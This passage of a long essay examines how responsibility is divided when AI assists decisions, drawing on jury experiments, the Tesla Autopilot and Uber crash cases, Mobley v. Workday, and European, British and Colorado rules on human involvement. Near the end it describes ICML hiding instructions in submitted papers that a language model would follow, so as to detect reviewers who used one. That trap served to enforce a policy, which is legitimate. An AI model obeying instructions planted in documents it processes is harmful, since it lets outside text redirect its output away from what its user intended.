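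Longin and colleagues found that people held a driver less responsible when an AI helped than when the AI was off. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held an employee more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. People may hold someone most responsible when they act alone, less when an AI helps, and least when another person helps. No single experiment here tested all three.

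The amount of information in the story matters too. Carro and Lagnado spelled out who had chosen to hack the bank, so people could blame the AI for something it had done. In the lending stories, participants had to guess who had made the choice, and they may have assumed that a human was in charge. The way the question is asked also matters. On a single slider, assigning more blame to the person means assigning less to the AI, but separate scales allow people to blame both heavily. "Responsible" is also vaguer than "deserves blame", and a participant might use it to mean only that the loans were the employee's job.

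Differences in the task may explain other conflicting findings. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people, unlike participants in the lending studies, blamed an AI more when they saw more of a mind in it. But in Joo's stories the AI itself committed the violation, for example by showing violent videos to children, and participants did not have to divide blame for an error between teammates.

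### When the AI turns out to have been right

People may judge someone more harshly for rejecting an AI's good advice than for making the same mistake without AI advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. These jurors blamed the radiologist more if an AI had detected the abnormality.

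Mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Telling them how often the AI made errors also reduced perceived liability. A follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested with 282 participants whether the radiologist's procedure mattered. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants found fault when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist looked at it twice. The radiologist missed a bleed in both cases, so participants were giving credit for evidence of independent judgement.

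These results give professionals a reason to defer to the AI even when they doubt it. The loan officer's incentive is more lopsided than the radiologist's, because the bank will see that the model was right if she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, but nobody will find out if she signs a refusal for an applicant who would have repaid.

### Telling jurors that they can't blame the AI

A court can't make an AI pay, so any blame people want to put on it has to go elsewhere. Real verdicts can't show where, because juries don't have the option of assigning fault to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore had 199 Americans act as jurors in a preregistered experiment about accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Each participant judged two cases and divided the fault among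 the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the participants, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases.

The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had begun with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
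|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Only the first of these treated the company as fully responsible for its AI. In 71 of the 97 divisions that originally gave the AI some blame, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Many of them had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, as the second did. By a stricter measure that allows for this scaling, the victim's or the user's share grew relative to the company's in 26 of 95 cases. No group answered twice without learning the rule about AI, so some of these changes may just be second thoughts.

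The pattern resembles the moral crumple zone, but here the victim can also end up with the machine's share of the blame. In a final round, participants saw how the percentages they assigned would affect compensation, and they rarely changed them enough to alter who had to pay.

### Whether using AI makes people feel less responsible

How responsible a person feels is distinct from how much others blame them. Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of having caused something from the judgement a person makes on reflection. They often measure the feeling indirectly, using people's tendency to perceive their own voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are.

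*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this method in a simple game. A participant pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. Participants underestimated the time between pressing the key and hearing the computer's voice, but not the time between the voice and the movement. They seem to have felt that they caused the computer's response but not the movement that followed. When asked directly, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, but not if the computer had picked it at random.

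The computer was not an AI, and nobody moved the character directly for comparison, so the experiment can't show that giving instructions weakens the sense of agency. Didion and colleagues cite earlier work by Coyle and others that comes closer. In that work, a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of assistance reduced it, even when the assistance helped them reach their goals.

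The evidence is thinner for AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote without AI or prompted it themselves. The published statistics imply that the study had only about 12 participants. A review, *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), reports that people may take more risks with an AI partner than with a human one, and attributes this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility.

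Users interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), however, most commonly said that chatbots had strengthened their agency. They meant that they could shape their lives better, for example by working out in advance how an interview would go. Someone can feel more capable in this sense and still feel less responsible for a particular decision.

Feeling responsible also may not change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for driving one. But their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

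That is a reason to give more weight to choices with real consequences. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues involved real money, and people cheated more when they could give a program a vague goal. The researchers had expected vaguer instructions to make delegation more popular, but about half of the participants delegated whichever kind of instruction was available, so they did not seem to delegate in order to avoid blame.

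Köbis and colleagues measured how honest participants were but did not measure how responsible they felt. Participants who cheated may have felt less responsible for a lie delivered by a program, or they may have felt just as responsible and found it easier to deny their responsibility. In the lending stories, people accepted more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI, but they accepted it only on a slider, which had no consequences for them.

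## Legal doctrines of joint action and divided fault

Judges have developed several doctrines to decide who is responsible, and so who pays or goes to prison, when more than one party helped to cause a harm. The doctrines differ in how many of the parties must have done wrong and in how they must be connected, but the defendant always has to be a person or an organisation. An AI is neither, so responsibility for its part in a harm falls on whoever made, deployed or used it, if it falls on anyone. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

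### Two guilty minds, or one

Complicity makes one person guilty of a crime that another commits. Both must have a guilty mind, and the helper must have meant to assist or encourage the crime. When people agree to commit a crime together, lawyers call this a common purpose. For about thirty years, English courts would convict someone of murder if they joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might kill during it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that this was an error, because foresight can be evidence of an intention to help but can't replace it.

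An AI can't supply either of the two minds. Suppose an AI agent proposes a fraud and its user tells it to go ahead. The user can't be an accomplice, because there is no main offender for him to assist. A prosecutor would have to show that he committed the fraud himself.

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person can be guilty of a crime carried out through another human who lacks a guilty mind. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her to give it to the mother's baby as medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the nurse had ignored her instructions and the five-year-old didn't understand what the bottle contained. Because the doctrine requires only one guilty mind, it suits AI much better than complicity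 does. A court could also treat the AI as a tool and reach the same result.

In the loan case the roles are reversed, because the AI proposes the refusal and a person carries it out. The officer could still be a manager's instrument. If the manager chose the college default rate in order to keep one group out, and the officer signed the refusal without knowing this, the manager would have the guilty mind.

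American employment law has a similar doctrine, called the "cat's paw" after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital executive dismissed a technician partly because of accusations from supervisors who resented his service as an army reservist. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable in such a case even if the person who made the final decision had no prejudice. But the doctrine applies only if some human involved was prejudiced, so it would not cover a case where the only bias was one a model learned from old loan records without anyone intending it.

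### Answering for someone else

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it supervised them. If the officer refuses an applicant because of race, the bank is liable. The bank can't be vicariously liable for its model in the same way, because a model can't commit a legal wrong.

Courts can avoid this problem by treating what the software does as the company's own act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

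Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, such as a broker who sells shares for a client. The agent must be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the company behind a program can be an agent, which is the basis of *Mobley v. Workday*.

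Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every application failed. Federal law against discrimination covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much the software did automatically and how much authority it had over the decision.

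Agency law normally makes a principal liable for what its agent does, but Mobley uses it to try to hold the agent liable for its part in its principals' decisions. The case also weakens the defence that a vendor's model only makes recommendations. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. The main issue was whether Workday's system had a *disparate impact* on applicants over 40, meaning that it disadvantaged them, whether or not anyone intended this. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that common evidence could settle this issue, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. If that view holds, the claim about the software doesn't split into separate cases just because a recruiter at one firm reviewed the recommendations carefully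 and a recruiter at another approved them automatically.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, but HR Dive reports that the company's use of a recent Supreme Court ruling did not persuade Lin. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded that the resulting order of 6 March changed little. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that Lin ruled on 22 June that Workday must also face nationwide claims under California law, because it allegedly took part in the misconduct from its headquarters there. These rulings concern whether the claims can proceed, and Mobley still has to prove them.

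### Dividing the bill

Often two parties contribute to a harm without a common plan and without either acting for the other. For example, two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian. Lawyers call them concurrent wrongdoers. Each must have done something wrong that helped cause the harm, but neither needs to have known that the other existed.

Legal systems differ over who bears the risk that one wrongdoer can't pay. Suppose a refused applicant proves a loss of $50,000, a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the vendor and 40 per cent on the bank, and the vendor has gone bankrupt.

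| Rule | Bank pays | Applicant's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: each wrongdoer owes the whole amount | $50,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate liability: each owes only its own share | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Under the first rule, the bank can try to recover the vendor's share from the vendor, so the bank bears the risk of the bankruptcy. Under the second, the victim bears that risk. The more companies a decision passes through, the more likely it is that one of them can't pay or is beyond the court's reach.

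Product liability depends less on anyone's state of mind. It can apply without fault, so it doesn't matter that an AI can't be careless. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury. When a partly self-driving car crashes, a jury can consider both whether the car was defective and whether the driver was at fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the crash. Autopilot restricted the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised its speed to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop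 sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

Before the crash, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and didn't apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

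McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking, and accepted that stopping at signs was his job. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on using Autopilot. On the final trip, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from another lockout.

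McGee settled with the victims, who went to trial against only Tesla. Since Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing at the roadside, no one could blame them for relying on Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing.

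Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that the Model S met or exceeded industry standards, and that McGee had ignored clear warnings. It added that any safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing the maker would lead to more deaths. The victims' own experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

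The victims identified three safeguards that Tesla could have added: preventing drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitoring their attention with a camera, and making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The Chamber objects that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane could stop for threats that don't exist and be hit from behind.

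That is a reasonable objection to the third safeguard, but it doesn't apply to the other two. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. Tesla was also recording his lockouts and could have suspended his use of the feature. Nobody can be sure either safeguard would have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee might have dropped his phone anyway. But he might not have looked away for so long if he had known the car wasn't steering.

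The victims also argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, although he said he had probably watched videos about the car's features. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and faulty manufacture but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. She wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

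### From 129 million dollars to 243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Florida uses proportionate liability, so Tesla owed only its share of this compensation. The jury then added punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

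| | Losses found by the jury | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59m | $19.47m |
| Angulo | $70m | $23.10m |
| Total compensation | $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages | | $200m |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57m |

Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) gives the award as $329 million, which is the punitive damages plus all the compensation, before subtracting McGee's share of $86.43 million. The victims can't collect that share from Tesla, no matter how little McGee's settlement paid them.

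As with the single slider in the lending experiments, jurors couldn't put full blame on both McGee and Tesla. They also couldn't assign Autopilot a share of its own, so they had to either blame Tesla for Autopilot's silence before the crash or excuse it.

The punitive damages are harder to defend than the compensation. Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm that writes from the defence side, says Bloom let the jury consider them because the marketing and the testimony about the design and warnings could show that Tesla consciously disregarded known risks. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, objects that the jury found Tesla liable under a doctrine that requires no fault and made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability. It also cites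 *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on similar facts in 2025.

Even if Tesla deserved punishment, the division of fault affects how much. Florida caps most punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla would apply the cap to its own share:

3 × $42.57m = $127.71m

If the cap were calculated from the whole loss, it would be $387 million, well above the award. Tesla gives the example of a defendant who is 1 per cent responsible for a $300,000 loss and would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. That does look excessive, but punitive damages are for the defendant's own conduct, and designing a dangerous product is no less wrong because a customer was even more careless with it. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation, $42.57 million.

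Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page.

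The case also shows how much victims depend on the maker's records. Electrek reports that Tesla told the victims that certain crash data did not exist, that an independent researcher later recovered it, and that Bloom then sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Victims with less money or less determined lawyers might never have found the data.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a year before McGee's crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone.

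The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

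Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of her death. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

In both cases a person stopped watching while a machine drove, and the machine failed to act on what it had detected. The Florida driver settled and a jury judged the company, whereas in Arizona Uber settled and the state prosecuted the driver, Vasquez. Much of this difference comes from the kind of law involved. A civil jury can assign a company a third of the fault, but a criminal court has to find a defendant either guilty or not guilty. Uber's failings could count in favour of a lighter sentence for Vasquez, but the court couldn't assign Uber a share of the fault when it convicted her. Convicting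 a company usually also requires proof that particular people in it had guilty minds, which is difficult when many employees each made a small decision about the design.

Vasquez had less excuse than McGee in one respect, because watching the road was her job. But she had less say in the arrangement. McGee bought his car and chose to use Autopilot that day, whereas Uber decided how its system would behave and that she would monitor it alone. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than McGee does, although she could have prevented the death by looking up.

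### Who pays the refused applicants

Most of these doctrines offer little help to the people the bank turned down. Complicity requires a shared criminal purpose, and nobody at the bank had one. The cat's paw doctrine applies only if someone chose the model's criteria out of prejudice. Vicarious liability makes the bank responsible if the officer herself broke the law, but she may have done nothing wrong if she couldn't have seen the pattern.

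Product liability, which succeeded against Tesla, generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, and a refused loan causes no physical injury. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and leaves discrimination and purely financial loss to other laws.

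The applicants' best claim is therefore against the bank, for using criteria with a disparate impact, which they can pursue without proving that anyone intended it. They might also reach the vendor, either as the bank's agent, as in *Mobley*, or directly, because federal fair-lending rules define a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions. Such claims have had less federal support since an executive order of April 2025 told the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government notes. States can still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

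Even with the right doctrine, an applicant may be unable to prove that the discrimination affected *her*. In the earlier example of a model whose errors interacted with the officer's rule, the bank wrongly refused 16 of 100 qualified applicants in group B and 4 of 100 in group A. At group A's rate, the bank would still have refused four people in group B, so the gap accounts for 12 of the 16 refusals. On those figures alone, each of the 16 has a 75 per cent chance of being one of the 12. A civil claimant normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so all 16 could succeed. If the bank had refused seven people in group B instead, the gap would account for three refusals. Each of the seven would have a 43 per cent chance of being one of the three, so all seven could fail, even though three of them would have received loans at group A's rate. A regulator can act on the pattern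 without identifying those three, but its settlement need not compensate them.

An applicant has even less to rely on if the model's error in her case is isolated and unforeseeable. Her loss is financial, no one was careless and there is no discrimination to prove. This is Matthias's responsibility gap, and it leaves her with no one to sue. A legislature could close it by making lenders pay for every wrongful refusal regardless of fault. But she would still have to show that the refusal was wrong, and without the loan she can't prove that she would have repaid it.

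## Accountability: when a human signature counts as a decision

An applicant who is refused a loan may be entitled to learn why and to have someone review her case, even if she can't prove that she would have repaid it. But in Europe and Colorado these rights depend partly on how much a person was involved in the decision, and the bank can point to the loan officer's signature as proof that a person made it.

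Legislators, courts and regulators have each tried to define when the officer's signature counts as a decision. They differ over what she has to know and do, who has to prove that she did it, and what the applicant gains if she didn't.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give her side, contest the result and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind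 the decision.

European authorities don't read the word "solely" so literally that a bank could escape all this by having someone click "approve". In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators adopted guidance that requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

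### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with another way around Article 22. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as the vendor says at our bank.

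The Court interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, as the article also requires. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency can lawfully do it only under one of the three exceptions.

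The Court also reasoned that if only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank could not have given her one either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The ruling closes this gap and still allows for two decisions about the same loan, one by the agency and one by the lender.

The evidence of influence is the weaker part of the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. As with the loan officer's entropy score, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a bank's officers follow the score or independently find the same unpaid debts in the files. A court dealing with a particular lender would need to know whether anyone there looks at anything else when the score is low.

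Unlike OQ's lender, our bank runs the vendor's model itself, so the applicant knows whom to ask. The Court's broad sense of "decision" might still cover the model's recommendation if officers nearly always follow it, but the ruling doesn't settle that.

### Britain's test, and a duty to ask questions

Britain rewrote its own version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new test has been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

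Whether a human made the decision matters less in Britain than in the EU. Unless it uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, a British lender may refuse loans automatically without meeting any of the EU's three exceptions. It must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The lender therefore gains less by pretending that an officer decided, although doing so would still let it avoid those duties.

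An older duty, which judges developed without machines in mind, also requires public officials in England to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock framed the issue this way in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling, and the education secretary had ordered it to go ahead with the plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled the order unlawful.

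Samiul Huq, writing on public law, argues that this *Tameside* duty to inquire applies to officials who accept AI advice. That fits how English courts treat advice from people. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that a minister knows whatever his civil servants know. By the same reasoning, an official who approves a model's recommendation can't be assumed to know the information behind it. If she ran a public loan scheme and turned someone down because of a score, she would need at least a rough idea of what the score measured and whether it suited that applicant.

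In practice the duty is fairly light. Judges let officials decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An official who relied on a well-tested model in an ordinary case would probably meet the duty, but one who had heard complaints about the model and asked nothing might not.

The duty doesn't bind a private bank, but it shows what the test of meaningful involvement can miss. An officer may be thoroughly involved in a refusal, reading the whole file and hesitating over it, without ever asking whether the model works for applicants like this one.

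### Colorado makes the bank prove it

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about lending, hiring, housing and several other matters. It covers such a decision if an AI's output "materially influences" it, even if the decision isn't fully automated. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Calculators are exempt, and so are spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

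California's rules take effect on the same day but have a much higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems whose output a business uses without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the bank's officer met all three conditions, California's rules would not apply to the bank, but Colorado's still could if the model's output had influenced her decision.

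It is hard to tell from outside whether a score swayed someone, so Colorado starts from a presumption. The state's attorney general adopted the details on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, under which a score, ranking or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the company reviewed it before or during the decision-making. The company can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that she:

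- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review, and expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the company decided against the AI's output also counts in its favour. In one official example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. An employer whose manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

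Businesses objected to an October draft that applied the presumption when the reviewer had seen the AI's output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply to a trained reviewer who reached the AI's conclusion on independent grounds, so Crenshaw wrote that the draft "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw also feared that it would give companies less reason to have people review decisions at all.

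Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the bank has it. A refused applicant can't find out how long the officer spent on her file or what else was on the screen. The state also chose the more lenient of two standards it had proposed in August, at least in the October draft. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, had judged that one easier for companies to satisfy.

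If the bank can't rebut the presumption, it has 30 days to explain the refusal and the AI's role in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask the bank to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to give her a "meaningful human review". The second reviewer must be trained for the task and understand the model's limits and the main factors behind its output. This reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, be able to override the refusal, and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the adopted rules prohibit AI from assisting in this review and give the bank 45 days to finish it.

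PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules extend to how lenders manage existing accounts. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a decision, not whether anyone discriminated.

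### Oversight whoever decides

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and its oversight, whether or not a person made the final decision. It classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

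Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of it. That is a modest aim, given that doctors trained to criticise a chatbot's output still did worse when it contained planted errors. The article also concerns what an overseer is able to do, so a developer could comply fully and still sell the system to a bank whose officers never disagree with its output.

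Suppose one loan officer signs the model's refusals unread, while another reads each file, sees the recommendation and agrees with it. Both have the authority to override. The four sets of rules would probably treat them as follows:

| Rule | Officer who signs unread | Officer who reads and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The refusal is solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | The refusal is hers, though the score may be a separate automated decision if it nearly always settles the matter |
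| UK test | No meaningful involvement, so the bank owes the applicant safeguards | Meaningful involvement, unless the profiling left her little to decide |
| Colorado | The bank can't rebut the presumption, so it owes an explanation and, where reasonable, a review | The bank can rebut the presumption if it kept evidence of her work |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system may meet the design rules, but the bank's oversight looks inadequate | Oversight is working, and every duty still applies |

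Under the first three rules, the second officer's care can reduce the bank's duties to the applicant. This is odd from the applicant's perspective, since she may learn less about the model because the officer took her file seriously. It also gives the bank a reason to make an officer's involvement look more meaningful than it was. The AI Act avoids this because a bank can't escape its duties by showing that the officer did her job.

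### Reviewers who can't defend their reviews

Peer review raises a similar problem, since conferences rely on reviewers to judge a paper's merits and recommend whether to accept it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on language models for 2026. The strict policy banned reviewers from using them. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their prose, but limited how much of the critical assessment or the writing of the review they could delegate.

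ICML enforced the strict policy by hiding instructions in the papers. A human reader would not notice them, but a language model would follow them and leave a trace in the review. Ye recounts that ICML then rejected hundreds of papers submitted by reviewers whose reviews appeared to break the rule.

Reviewers who agree to a ban on using models and then ignore it have little reason to object to a penalty. But ICML's trap showed only that a model had processed the paper, not whether the reviewer had also read it or could defend the criticisms in the review. It would also miss a reviewer who borrowed a friend's opinion or reworded the model's objections. Anthropic's planted command was a better test of judgement because it showed whether people would stop a bad proposal.

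Ye instead proposes that institutions identify the judgements that matter most. In a peer review, these include how novel the paper is, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. For each one, someone would have to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. Reviewers would not have to keep every prompt, but they would describe what the AI did, since polishing a sentence is very different from recommending rejection.

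Colorado's evidence about time, authority and expertise concerns how the officer reached her decision. Ye's conditions also concern what happens afterwards, and at the bank different people would have to meet them. The officer may be able to explain why an applicant failed the criteria, but only the managers can explain why those criteria are the right ones. To correct a mistake, someone must be able to reopen a refusal. The officer may not have that power, and she won't have it if the bank dismisses her.

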